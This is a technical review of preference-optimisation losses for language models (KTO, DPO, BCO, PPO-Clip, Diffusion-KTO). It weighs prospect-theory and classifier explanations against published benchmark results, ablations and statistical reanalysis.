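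Long outputs leave much more room for the score to rise, but a high score doesn't mean the policy is likely to write the output. Suppose the reference model gives an answer a probability of $e^{-300}$ and training adds 100 nats. At β = 0.1 and $z_0=0$, the classifier now assigns a probability above 99.99% to the answer being desirable, yet the policy's probability of writing it is only $e^{-200}$, which in practice means never. A policy can thus separate the labelled outputs almost perfectly and still write much the same text as before. Whether its text improves depends on how the network generalises to outputs outside the dataset, which the separation between the two labelled sets doesn't determine.

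### DPO and the tests of the divergence account

For DPO, Haldar and colleagues prove only that the minimum loss is at least a positive constant times $-\mathrm{TV}$. This bound adds little, since DPO's loss is never negative and $-\mathrm{TV}$ is never positive. They then define a new divergence directly from DPO's loss and calculate it for pairs of bell curves set increasingly far apart. This divergence levels off sooner than total variation, Jensen-Shannon or KL divergence, which they take as a sign that DPO is worse at separating distributions that are already far apart.

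They believe that DPO's ideal policy also depends on $R$, but they could not prove it. It does when the two answers in each pair are independent draws, one from each set. The odds that $a$ is the preferred answer in a pair of $a$ and $b$ are then $R(a)/R(b)$, and DPO's loss on that pair is lowest when the difference in $\beta r_\theta$ equals the logarithm of those odds. Setting $\beta r_\theta=\log R$ plus a constant for each prompt achieves this for all pairs at once, so DPO's ideal policy is the same as BCO's in this case.

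In their safety experiments, Haldar and colleagues used a helpful answer as the desirable output for ordinary prompts and a stock refusal as the undesirable one. For harmful prompts, the refusal was the desirable output and a harmful answer the undesirable one. They trained five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and measured how far apart safe and harmful prompts lay in each model's internal representations. KTO separated them more than DPO did on all five models, and BCO separated them more than KTO did on four. Adversarial prompts succeeded less often against BCO than against KTO on all five models. The gap was largest on Mistral 7B, where they succeeded 3% of the time against BCO and 40% against KTO.

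The ranking fits the divergence account only loosely. Across all the trained models, the correlation between separation and attack success was only −0.44. BCO's advantage didn't extend to general usefulness. When GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of Haldar and colleagues' own KL-based method, KTO won more often than BCO on three of the five models.

A further test compared ordinary preference data with data in which one answer is a refusal. In the preference data, both answers to a safe prompt are helpful, so the two classes overlap more. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, switching from preference data to refusal data increased the separation for all four methods, by 15% for DPO, 27% for KTO and over 100% for the other two, as one would expect of classifiers. But stock refusals are easy to recognize, and the labels followed a rule, so the experiment provides little evidence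 about how people value text.

### Binary cross-entropy and DPO

Jung and colleagues set out to explain why training on single labels works at all, and they did so by relating it to DPO. Take a pair of answers and write $s_w=\beta r_\theta(x,y_w)$ and $s_l=\beta r_\theta(x,y_l)$. DPO's loss is $-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)$. A classifier with offset δ that labels the first answer good and the second bad has a cross-entropy loss of $-\log\sigma(s_w-\delta)-\log\sigma(\delta-s_l)$. Let $a=s_w-\delta$ and $b=\delta-s_l$, so that $a+b=s_w-s_l$. Then

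$$\begin{aligned}
-\log\sigma(a+b)&=\log\big(1+e^{-(a+b)}\big)\\
-\log\sigma(a)-\log\sigma(b)&=\log\big[(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b})\big]\\
&=\log\big(1+e^{-(a+b)}+e^{-a}+e^{-b}\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The cross-entropy is always larger because $e^{-a}+e^{-b}$ is positive. Pushing it down therefore pushes down a ceiling on DPO's loss, and the classifier needs no pairs to do so, since each answer has its own term. (The published proof has $e^{-a}+e^{-b}$ outside the logarithm, a slip that doesn't affect the conclusion.)

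The offset changes this error term but not DPO's loss, in which δ cancels. Since $a+b$ is fixed for a given pair, $e^{-a}+e^{-b}$ is smallest when $a=b$, which means

$$\delta=\frac{s_w+s_l}{2}$$

Suppose training has made both answers less likely, with implied rewards of −10 nats for the good one and −30 for the bad one. At β = 0.1, DPO's loss is 0.13. The cross-entropy, summed over both answers, is 1.36 with no offset and 0.63 with an offset of −20 nats, the midpoint of the two rewards. KTO's reference point could not take that value because it is never negative.

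Unpaired data has no pairs to take midpoints of, so BCO uses the midpoint between the mean reward of desirable outputs and the mean reward of undesirable ones, smoothed over recent batches. This is an approximation, since the average error depends on both the means and the spread of the rewards.

Cross-entropy is an upper bound on DPO's loss, but KTO's loss is not. On any one example with the same offset, cross-entropy is also at least as large as KTO's loss. KTO's loss never exceeds the example's weight, while DPO's can grow without limit, so no multiple of KTO's loss can bound DPO's. Jung and colleagues therefore justify learning from single labels with cross-entropy, but not the flat tail that distinguishes KTO.

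The bound also requires approved and disapproved outputs to have the same mix of prompts. If a model writes well and codes badly, users will mostly approve of answers to writing prompts and disapprove of answers to coding prompts. BCO corrects for this by weighting each disapproved output by how common its kind of prompt is among approved examples relative to disapproved ones. If a kind of prompt makes up 10% of approved examples and 40% of disapproved ones, its disapproved outputs get a weight of 0.25. A small second classifier estimates these ratios from the text of the prompts.

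### BCO against KTO

Jung and colleagues compared the methods on StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral 7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. On Anthropic-HH, a set of preferences between chatbot answers, KTO raised the win rate over the starting model about half as much as DPO did. Cross-entropy without an offset also trailed DPO. Adding the midpoint offset improved it on both models and both datasets they tried, and it beat DPO in two of the four combinations. Both datasets had matched prompts, so the second correction did not apply.

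To test that correction, they built training sets in which approved outputs came mostly from one kind of task and disapproved outputs mostly from another. When only a quarter of the data had matched prompts, KTO and the uncorrected version of BCO made StableLM worse than its starting point on the task with mostly disapproved outputs, while full BCO still improved it. In a simulation of user feedback, where a top helpfulness score counted as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down, KTO failed to improve StableLM on two of three datasets.

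The offset and the prompt weights each add a modest gain. On one of those datasets, StableLM trained with plain cross-entropy won 12.2% of comparisons against GPT-3.5. Adding the offset raised this to 13.8%, adding the prompt weights raised it to 14.8%, and adding both raised it to 16.2%. The combined gain is about the sum of the two separate gains, though Jung and colleagues describe it as much larger than either.

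Their training settings may also have put KTO at a disadvantage, because they used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for every method. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting KTO at five times that rate with the same type of optimiser, and report that KTO's best rate is usually two to ten times DPO's.

Ma and colleagues later compared BCO and KTO on a task that involves no approval or disapproval. They adapted Mistral 7B to individual users by treating a user's own past writing as desirable and other people's writing as undesirable. BCO scored higher than KTO on all ten measures of overlap with the user's actual text, by 0.002 to 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both usually did worse than supervised fine-tuning on the user's writing alone.

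Ma and colleagues attribute the failure to the negative examples. Other people's writing shares a lot with the user's, including basic competence at the task, and training penalised those shared qualities too. They fixed this with a correction from classification theory for data in which only the positive labels are reliable. It subtracts an estimate of the loss due to positive examples hidden among the supposed negatives. The corrected method beat KTO, BCO and supervised fine-tuning on all ten measures. This is a practical point in favour of the classifier account, because prospect theory has no obvious counterpart to the correction.

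BCO's lead over KTO is harder to interpret because the two methods differ in both the offset and the shape of the loss. Ma and colleagues name the offset as the main difference. The Anthropic-HH results support this, since cross-entropy did well only with a better offset. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO got worse when they kept its reference point and replaced the bounded curve with a logarithmic one. BCO's results therefore don't prove that the logarithm is better. Separating the two effects would require training both losses with both offsets, each at its best learning rate.

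### What the equivalence leaves open

A defender of the prospect-theory account can accept all the algebra and still object that it gives no reason to think KTO's particular curve and reference point suit human feedback. The lower bound from total variation holds for any function with values between 0 and 1, including a straight ramp with flat ends or a logistic curve with any β and any offset.

Classification theory also gives a non-psychological reason to choose a bounded loss, since one that treats the two labels symmetrically can tolerate certain kinds of label noise. The BCO bound yields a specific offset, but for cross-entropy rather than KTO's loss.

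The history favours the psychological account somewhat more. Ethayarajh and colleagues took the reference point and the two-sided flattening from Tversky and Kahneman, while Jung and colleagues began with KTO's success and looked for an explanation. They started from classification and chose cross-entropy, which never flattens for badly misclassified examples. Prospect theory was a useful source of ideas, but that doesn't make it the reason the method works.

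Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that preferences between answers don't determine how much people value each one. Suppose two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, or of 11 and 10. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that 73% of people prefer the first answer in both cases. With β = 1 and the reference point held at zero, the answers' values are 0.73 and 0.50 in the first case, and both are above 0.9999 in the second. A loss fitted to comparisons can't distinguish these cases, but a classifier trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels can, because almost everyone would approve of both answers in the second case. This is a reason to prefer labels on single outputs to comparisons, and it is compatible with both accounts of KTO.

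Ethayarajh and colleagues make claims about psychology that vary in strength. They chose the term "human-aware" by analogy with "hardware-aware" software, which engineers design around a machine's limits, and they deny that a simple loss could be fully aware of human behaviour. They also claim that methods such as DPO succeed partly because their losses are human-aware. This stronger claim is empirical, and rewriting human-aware losses as classifiers doesn't refute it. Neither does the success of BCO, because its loss also has the main feature that Ethayarajh and colleagues require of a human-aware loss: it applies an increasing function to the implied reward minus a reference point.

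## The results that need explaining

The prospect-theory account and the classifier account are both explanations of the same surprising result from 2024. Ethayarajh and colleagues took datasets of preference pairs, split each pair into one desirable and one undesirable output, and trained models on the separate outputs with KTO. Splitting discards the information about which two outputs a person had compared. These models still performed about as well as models trained with DPO on the intact pairs, and sometimes better.

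### From 1 to 30 billion parameters

The largest experiment used Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. The training data combined Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant (crowdsourced conversations) and SHP (preferences between Reddit answers). GPT-4 compared each model's answers with answers from the datasets, judging helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred its answer.

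After supervised fine-tuning, KTO and DPO had similar win rates at every model size. For models of up to 7 billion parameters, this is weak evidence that the methods are equally good, because DPO and the other methods that Ethayarajh and colleagues tested alongside it added almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning. KTO could match DPO at those sizes without having much effect either.

The clearest differences appeared without supervised fine-tuning. KTO alone beat DPO alone on all three Llama models, and the gap was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters (p < 0.01), even after correcting for multiple comparisons. KTO was also the only method in the experiment that did about as well without supervised fine-tuning as with it, which it did at 13 and 30 billion parameters.

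Part of this gap comes from answer length. Without supervised fine-tuning, DPO made answers much longer, and the models rambled and invented whole conversations. KTO kept answers about as long as the fine-tuned model's. GPT-4 also judged conciseness, so rambling could lower DPO's win rate even when an answer began well. Supervised fine-tuning didn't always prevent the problem. In one published sample, a 30-billion-parameter Llama model trained with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO recommended some television shows, then wrote the user's next questions and answered them.

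KTO was trained at DPO's learning rate, which is usually too low for KTO, so the 2024 results may understate its performance. They may also understate the performance of DPO without supervised fine-tuning, since a learning rate that works after fine-tuning may not work without it.

### Mistral 7B and the human judges

A second experiment tested whether KTO benefited from the pairs in its training data. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, once with all the outputs for each prompt and once with a single output per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The table gives win rates against the dataset's answers, with 90% intervals.

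| Model | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B before training | 52.5% ± 3.7 | |
| DPO | 60.0% ± 3.7 | 62.1% ± 5.7 |
| KTO, all outputs | 65.2% ± 3.6 | 72.9% ± 5.3 |
| KTO, one output per prompt | 63.1% ± 3.6 | |
| Official instruction-tuned Mistral 7B | 62.1% ± 3.1 | |

The widths of the intervals imply about 480 GPT-4 comparisons for each of the models trained in this experiment. That is close to the 512 outputs sampled in the worked example in ContextualAI's *Human-Aware Loss Functions (HALOs)*, the code library behind the 2024 experiments. With 480 comparisons per method, KTO's lead of 5.2 points over DPO has a 95% interval of about −1 to 11 points. With one output per prompt the lead is 3.1 points, and the interval is about −3 to 9. KTO evidently doesn't need paired data to work, but GPT-4's judgements don't establish that it beats DPO here. (A further test, in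 which KTO lost most of its desirable examples, also depends on how the two labels are weighted.)

The human evaluation is stronger evidence. Ethayarajh and colleagues drew 256 multi-turn prompts from the OpenAssistant test set, and workers at an outside annotation service chose between a model's answer and the dataset's. The workers skipped questions that needed specialist knowledge, such as coding, which left 214 comparisons per method. KTO won 72.9% of its comparisons and DPO won 62.1%. The difference is significant at the 5% level, but its 95% interval is wide, from about 2 to 20 points.

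The workers never compared a KTO answer directly with a DPO answer, and the evaluation covers one model and one dataset. GPT-4 agreed with the workers on 68.7% of the KTO comparisons and 65.9% of the DPO comparisons. Random verdicts with the same overall win rates as GPT-4's and the workers' would agree about 57% of the time for KTO and 52% for DPO. GPT-4's verdicts are therefore only a rough guide to individual human judgements.

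### The Zephyr results

The largest gain came from Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. Ethayarajh and colleagues started from its supervised version, trained it on one pass through UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences from an AI model, and tested the resulting models on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Supervised only | DPO | KTO | KTO, one output per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
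| GSM8K (school maths) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (instructions, GPT-4 Turbo as judge) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| Average | 35.9 | 36.1 | 39.9 | 39.7 |

KTO's average is 3.8 points above DPO's, and GSM8K accounts for 60% of that lead. KTO lost more than five points on TydiQA. The version with one output per prompt used half the data and avoided that loss, which brought its average almost level with full KTO.

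The GSM8K scores also suggest that the test was small. Ethayarajh and colleagues report nine scores for models trained on this data, including variants of KTO, and all are multiples of 0.5. On the full test set of 1,319 problems, a score rounded to one decimal place would be a multiple of 0.5 about one time in five, so all nine would be multiples about once in two million times. A test of 200 problems would produce only multiples of 0.5, and a score of 53.5% would mean 107 correct answers. The instructions for ContextualAI's library don't give a sample size for GSM8K, so 200 is an inference.

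If it is right, each GSM8K score has a 95% interval of about ±7 points, and the 13.5-point gap between KTO and DPO has an interval of about 4 to 23. KTO very probably did better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Smaller differences on the same benchmark, such as the 3.5 points between KTO with all outputs and KTO with one per prompt, could easily be due to chance. The intervals also cover only the choice of test problems, and retraining with a different random seed might shift the scores further.

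### Independent comparisons

Other researchers have had mixed results with KTO. Jung and colleagues found that it trailed DPO on Anthropic-HH, but Haldar and colleagues found that it separated safe from harmful prompts better than DPO did.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, on material unlike their training data. They trained the models on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. In a second task, they trained on answers from an engineering forum and tested on questions from a cooking forum. GPT-5-nano compared the models' outputs with human-written references. On the forum questions, its judgments matched those of human annotators on 62% to 80% of comparisons, about as often as the annotators agreed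 with each other.

The table gives win rates in the new domain for models prepared in three ways. The first used text from both domains for supervised fine-tuning, and the second used text from the new domain only. Both used preferences from the old domain. In the third, a larger model wrote answers for the new domain, and these answers served as the preferred outputs in both stages of training.

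| Model and training data | News, DPO | News, KTO | Cooking, DPO | Cooking, KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, both domains | 68.5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 66.3 |
| Llama, new domain | 56.8 | 56.4 | 64.7 | 58.3 |
| Llama, synthetic | 78.5 | 83.0 | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| OLMo, both domains | 66.9 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 54.7 |
| OLMo, new domain | 60.4 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 54.7 |
| OLMo, synthetic | 72.3 | 70.2 | 65.3 | 66.0 |

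DPO leads in nine of the twelve comparisons, although four of the twelve gaps are under two points. The choice of training data usually matters more than the choice between DPO and KTO, as Karouzos and colleagues also conclude.

Two further settings used no material from the new domain. On news summaries with Llama, DPO led by 58 to 41 in one and KTO led by 51 to 38 in the other. One setting skipped supervised fine-tuning, but the paper's text and its results table differ on which. So the results can't confirm or contradict the 2024 finding that KTO does better than DPO without that stage.

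KTO did better on safety. Karouzos and colleagues trained models on prompts about cybercrime and tested them on prompts about violence, using an automated filter to flag unsafe answers. They conclude that KTO offers the best balance of safety and robustness among the methods that don't use synthetic data. KTO's results still depended heavily on the preparation. With Llama and no synthetic data, between 35.5% and 70.5% of its answers passed the filter, compared with 32.9% before any training.

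KTO also kept the summaries more varied than DPO did. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 summaries of each article and measured how much they differed in meaning. Among Llama models trained only on Reddit data, the score was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after KTO and 0.24 after DPO.

The learning rates may explain much of this pattern. Karouzos and colleagues list a rate of $10^{-5}$ for DPO and $8\times10^{-7}$ for KTO, about a twelfth as high, although KTO usually needs the higher rate of the two. A model that has barely changed in training will keep most of its variety and gain little in quality. With synthetic data, KTO finished within 0.7 points of supervised fine-tuning alone for both models and both tasks. Supervised fine-tuning alone had already reached 83.4% on news summaries with Llama, so KTO's 4.5-point lead over DPO there reflects a loss under DPO. KTO had a larger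 effect when OLMo had supervised fine-tuning on both domains, raising its win rate on news from 40.4% to 62.1%.

Because KTO's learning rate was also low in the experiments by Jung and colleagues, neither study can show which loss is better when each uses its own best rate. The 2024 experiments have the same limitation, so how KTO ranks against DPO is still unclear.

### Success without human judgement

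KTO's labels don't have to come from a person. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) took their labels from software tests. A model wrote eight programs for each programming problem, and they kept up to one that passed the tests and one that failed. KTO then treated the passing program as desirable and the failing one as undesirable.

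A program can fail because of one faulty line, and KTO then makes the whole program less likely, including the parts that work. Nechnech and colleagues therefore had the models write programs as separate functions, tested each function, and added a KTO loss for each one. With Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small code model, this improved on ordinary KTO by 11.5% on BigCodeBench Hard and 7.7% on LiveCodeBench, two difficult programming benchmarks. These appear to be relative gains. The model scored 5.4% on BigCodeBench Hard before training, so the first improvement amounts to less than one percentage point.

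In another experiment, a language model's judgments replaced the tests of individual functions. The language model marked many working functions as failures, and the models trained on its labels did worse. One would expect the same of a classifier, since classifiers learn better from more accurate labels.

Nobody experiences a gain or a loss when a program passes a test, so a theory of human utility can't explain why KTO works on these labels. The same problem arises for other losses that Ethayarajh and colleagues call human-aware. One of them, PPO-Clip, worked well on continuous control tasks with simulated robots, which no person judged. Even in the Zephyr experiment, KTO's largest gain was on maths problems with a single correct answer.

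The AI model behind Zephyr's training data may have been imitating human preferences. That would reconcile the Zephyr result with the psychological account, but it wouldn't explain results based on software tests, which involve no imitation. A better defense of the account is that KTO may work for more than one reason. Its bounded curve could help with any kind of label, and its resemblance to human valuation could provide an extra benefit when people are the judges.

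If there is such a benefit, KTO's lead over DPO should be larger with human judges than with automatic ones. In the Mistral experiment it was larger, at 10.8 points with human judges and 5.2 points with GPT-4, but the 95% interval for the difference between those leads runs from about −5 to 16 points. An experiment would need about 2,300 comparisons per method from each kind of judge to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5.6-point difference, which is more than ten times as many human comparisons as Ethayarajh and colleagues collected.

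## Does the theory predict which losses work?

Ethayarajh and colleagues claim that DPO and similar methods succeed partly because their losses are human-aware. If so, human-aware losses should train better models than other losses do, and changing a loss so that it represents human value less accurately should make it train worse models.

A loss is human-aware if it applies a value function to an output's implied reward minus a reference point. The value function must never decrease, and the reference point must be the average implied reward over some distribution of outputs. For DPO, that distribution contains only the dispreferred answer.

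### HALOs against other losses

For the direct test, Ethayarajh and colleagues used the same seven Pythia and Llama models, training data, GPT-4 judge and baseline answers as in their comparison of KTO with DPO. They trained each model with two HALOs (DPO and an offline version of PPO-Clip) and two losses outside the class (SLiC and conditional fine-tuning).

Offline PPO trains only on outputs already in the dataset, using a reward of +1 for preferred outputs and −1 for dispreferred ones instead of a reward model's scores. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the dispreferred one until the gap reaches a set size, and adds an ordinary supervised loss on good examples. Conditional fine-tuning trains the model to imitate both good and bad outputs, each tagged as good or bad. At test time, engineers supply the "good" tag.

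The two HALOs did at least as well as the other two losses at every model size, but the gap was significant only on the two Llama models with 13 billion or more parameters. Offline PPO kept up with DPO on every model except the largest, the 30-billion-parameter Llama. Its performance on the other six is surprising, because its rewards of +1 and −1 contain no information beyond the labels.

The four methods differ in much more than their membership of the class.

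| Method | HALO | Learns from | Reference model in the loss | Effect on bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | Pairs | Yes | Lowers them relative to the good answer, less and less as the gap grows |
| Offline PPO | Yes | Single outputs, scored +1 or −1 | Yes | Lowers them token by token, until clipping stops the push |
| SLiC | No | Pairs | No | Lowers them relative to the good answer, up to a fixed gap |
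| Conditional fine-tuning | No | Single outputs with a marker | No | Imitates them, under the marker for bad outputs |

Both HALOs compare the policy with a reference model, and neither of the other losses does. Anyone who thinks a reference model is simply a good safeguard against drift would have predicted the same ranking without any psychology. Conditional fine-tuning also never directly lowers the probability of a bad output, so its weakness may come from how it uses negative examples.

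The training settings favoured the HALOs too. Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default learning rate for all methods. They also put considerable work into stabilising offline PPO. They widened the clipping range for a token's probability from the usual 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value to 0.25 to 4 times, added a KL penalty, and gave the model a separate small network for predicting rewards. But they simplified SLiC by leaving out the step that samples from the reference model, because it was slow.

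The KL penalty makes it less clear which class the tested version of PPO belongs to, because the proof that PPO-Clip is a HALO covers only the clipped objective. If the penalty enters the loss as a separate term, it keeps growing after clipping has flattened the objective for a well-rewarded token. The token's total value then falls as its probability rises, which the definition of a HALO doesn't allow for a value function.

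Even without these problems, four losses are a small sample of two very broad classes. A random ranking of the four would put both HALOs on top one time in six. The experiment shows that these versions of DPO and PPO beat these versions of SLiC and conditional fine-tuning on two large Llama models, but it can't show that the human-aware form of the loss was the reason.

### Changing one part of KTO at a time

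A better-controlled test changes one part of the loss while keeping the model and data fixed. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this with KTO in the Zephyr experiment. The table gives scores on school maths (GSM8K) and reasoning tasks (BBH), along with the average over all six benchmarks where they report it.

| Version | GSM8K | BBH | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO, β = 0.1 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 39.9 |
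| Reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 38.1 |
| Concave value function (log-sigmoid) | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.4 |
| Straight-line value function (identity) | 42.0 | 6.1 | 29.7 |
| No reference model, $\lambda_D$ = 1.75 | 47.5 | 51.6 | 38.8 |
| β = 0.01 | 54.0 | 49.8 | |
| β = 0.5 | 45.0 | 51.8 | |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 35.9 |

The GSM8K test probably had only 200 problems. If so, the difference between two of these scores has a 95% margin of error of about ±10 points. The 11-point drop from the concave curve just exceeds that margin, while the 4-point drop from fixing the reference point at zero is well within it.

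KTO without a reference model still averages 2.7 points more than DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues remove the reference model by assuming that it gives every output the same probability. The margin then becomes the output's log-probability minus the average log-probability of the policy's own outputs, and the engineer no longer has to keep a second model in memory. The result weakens the suspicion that the HALOs won the earlier comparison only because they used a reference model, although that comparison used different models and data. This version is also more sensitive to $\lambda_D$ than standard KTO. With $\lambda_D$ at 1.5 or 2.0 instead of 1.75, it lost several points on both benchmarks.

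With the concave curve, KTO applies the logarithm of the logistic function to its margin, as DPO does. On all six benchmarks, including the four that the table leaves out, its scores are within a point of DPO's, except on GSM8K, where they differ by 2.5 points. KTO's weakness on multilingual questions also disappears, with the score rising to 36.6. So in this experiment the shape of the curve can account for nearly all of the difference between KTO and DPO. Learning from single labels and using a KL-based reference point made little difference once the curve was the same.

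With the identity function, the value equals the margin, so a gain of 20 nats is worth twice as much as a gain of 10. The BBH score then falls to 6.1. Many BBH questions offer a few fixed options, and guessing should score higher than this, so the trained model probably often failed to give an answer in the expected form. Its average on the other five benchmarks was 34.4, almost the same as DPO's 34.5, and on AlpacaEval 2 it beat DPO by 10.3 to 7.8. BBH scores are also sensitive to other settings, and one choice of $\lambda_D$ lowered the standard loss's BBH score to 30.5.

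The formula suggests why a linear value function is risky. Its slope is constant, and KTO passes no gradient through the reference point, so neither the reference point nor the reference model affects the size of an update. The update for a desirable output is therefore an ordinary supervised update, and the update for an undesirable output is the reverse of one. The loss falls without limit as the probability of an undesirable output falls, so nothing in the loss stops training from lowering that probability further.

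### What class membership predicts

Ethayarajh and colleagues say that KTO needs its reference point to count as a HALO. By that criterion, the version with the reference point set to zero is not a HALO, but it beats DPO, which is one. Under their description of the ablations, the concave and identity versions are still HALOs, so the HALOs in the table have averages from 29.7 to 39.9. Supervised fine-tuning, a non-HALO, is near the middle of that range at 35.9.

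ORPO, another method in the same experiment, supports the same conclusion. It combines supervised fine-tuning with a term that compares the odds of the two answers in a pair. It has no reference model, so it has no implied reward to put into a value function. It averaged 35.7, compared with 36.1 for DPO. On these benchmarks, whether a loss was a HALO was a poor predictor of how well it did.

The boundary of the class is also less firm than the ablation suggests. Ethayarajh and colleagues' revised proof that PPO-Clip is a HALO requires a reference point of zero, which they get by mixing the new and old policies in proportions that make the average implied reward over the mixture zero. The same mixture would work for KTO, so a version of KTO with its reference point fixed at zero would also be a HALO, and its good scores would no longer count against the theory. But membership in the class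 would then not predict which version of KTO is better, since both would belong to it.

The ablations show only that, in this one experiment, a curve that flattens at both ends did better than one that flattens at one end, which did better than a straight line. Whether this supports prospect theory as an explanation depends on why the flattening helps.

### Human value or resistance to outliers

One explanation is that KTO trains a better assistant because its S-shaped curve matches how people feel about gains and losses. DPO's concave curve fits people's caution about gains but not their willingness to take risks over losses. The alternative, statistical explanation is that some labels are wrong or uninformative, and a bounded loss stops the worst-fitting examples from dominating training.

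Shape alone can't distinguish between them, because any increasing curve with a floor and a ceiling levels off at both ends and so looks roughly like an S. The details are more informative, and the β settings help here.

The table below shows the slopes of four curves at large positive margins, calculated from their formulas, as a percentage of each curve's slope at a margin of 1 nat. The power curve is Tversky and Kahneman's, with α = 0.88.

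| Curve | Slope at 60 nats | Slope at 600 nats | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, β = 0.1 | 1% | 0% | 52.6 |
| Logistic, β = 0.01 | 92% | 1% | 49.8 |
| Power, α = 0.88 | 61% | 46% | Not tested |
| Identity | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |

For margins up to 60 nats, the logistic curve with β = 0.01 is almost a straight line, so it is nearly as risk-neutral as the identity function. Yet it trained a good model, with the highest GSM8K score of all the ablations, and the identity function did not. The two curves differ in shape only at extreme margins. A 300-token answer reaches −600 nats when each token has lost 2 nats on average, which is plausible for an undesirable output that training never stops pushing down. The size of the updates also differed, but the optimiser cancels most of a constant factor. The result favours the bounded-loss explanation, because the change from one curve to the other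 hardly affected how ordinary risks were treated but did change the far tail.

The power curve is a problem for the human-value explanation. It is the only curve in the table that psychologists fitted to people's choices, and at extreme margins it is much closer to the identity function than to either logistic curve. If matching human value were what mattered, a nearly straight curve should have been a reasonable choice. The curve for text may differ from the curve for money, as Ethayarajh and colleagues say, but then nobody has measured the human curve that KTO is supposed to match.

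The recommended values of β raise a similar difficulty. For models trained on UltraFeedback, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend β = 0.05 for Llama-3 8B after supervised fine-tuning and β = 0.5 for Qwen2.5 3B Instruct without it. In general, they find that low values suit large models that have already been fine-tuned and high values suit small models that haven't. If β measured the risk aversion of whoever gave the feedback, it shouldn't change tenfold while the feedback stays the same. Units could explain part of the change, since a nat may mean something different for different models. Even so, engineers choose β based on the model and the benchmark scores, so they learn nothing about people from its value.

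When Ethayarajh and colleagues explain why KTO can beat DPO on the same data, they rely partly on label noise themselves. Besides showing that KTO ignores extreme examples, they analyse contradictory preferences. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B. With equal weights on the two labels, KTO's ideal policy always gives A. DPO's ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by

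$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

which is about 58 at β = 0.1. If the reference model was more than 58 times as likely to write B as A, the ideal policy under DPO still writes B more often, against the majority. A factor of 58 is only 4.1 nats, a small gap between two answers of a few hundred tokens.

Following the majority helps if the other 40% of labels are mistakes, but if they come from people with different tastes, KTO completely overrides those people's preferences. Prospect theory doesn't cover this case because it describes how one person values outcomes, not how to combine the views of people who disagree.

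### Other curves, tested on images

The most direct comparison of value curves outside language comes from image generation. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues adapted KTO to diffusion models in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024). These models produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, and the adapted method, Diffusion-KTO, applies the value function at each step. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between images, and treated an image as desirable if someone had preferred it in at least one comparison.

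They tried three curves. The concave curve, the log-sigmoid, reduces the updates for images the model has already learned to favour. The convex curve, $-\log\sigma(-x)$, reduces the updates for images with a low implied reward. The logistic curve reduces both. (They call the concave curve loss-averse, although in Tversky and Kahneman's terms concavity is risk aversion.) The logistic curve gave the best images according to PickScore, an automatic predictor of human preferences that comes from the same project as the training data.

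Li and colleagues attribute this result to the smaller updates at both extremes, which they say make the method more robust to noisy and sometimes contradictory preferences. They say it is unclear whether assumptions about human behaviour beyond the reference point apply to image generation, and they call the choice of curve an open question.

Their toy experiment is more revealing because it involves no people. They trained small diffusion models to produce points on a plane, starting from a broad cloud centred at (0.5, 0.8). The desirable points came from a tighter cloud at (0.3, 0.8) and the undesirable ones from another at (0.3, 0.6). With the concave curve, the model avoided the undesirable cloud so strongly that it also missed the desirable one. With the convex curve, it behaved much like supervised fine-tuning and kept producing some undesirable points. The S-shaped logistic curve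 gave the best balance, even though the points have no value to anyone. The evidence is only suggestive, because it consists of plots of 3,500 samples.

It is also hard to say how much the curve contributes overall because four-fifths of the images in each training batch were desirable, which brings Diffusion-KTO close to supervised fine-tuning on good images. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later found the two methods almost level on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Diffusion-KTO scored higher in 7 of the 18 comparisons, which covered three sets of prompts and six automatic measures. In the 2024 paper, however, human judges preferred Diffusion-KTO's images to those of a supervised model 72% of the time.

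The 2026 paper also reports a test of curves, in which a clipped straight line beat the logistic curve, which beat the log-sigmoid and its convex counterpart. This result only appears to contradict the earlier test, because the curves here set the weight of each pair in the update, which corresponds to the slope of a value function and not to its height. The logistic curve, which the paper labels the Kahneman-Tversky form, is the weighting that DPO already uses.

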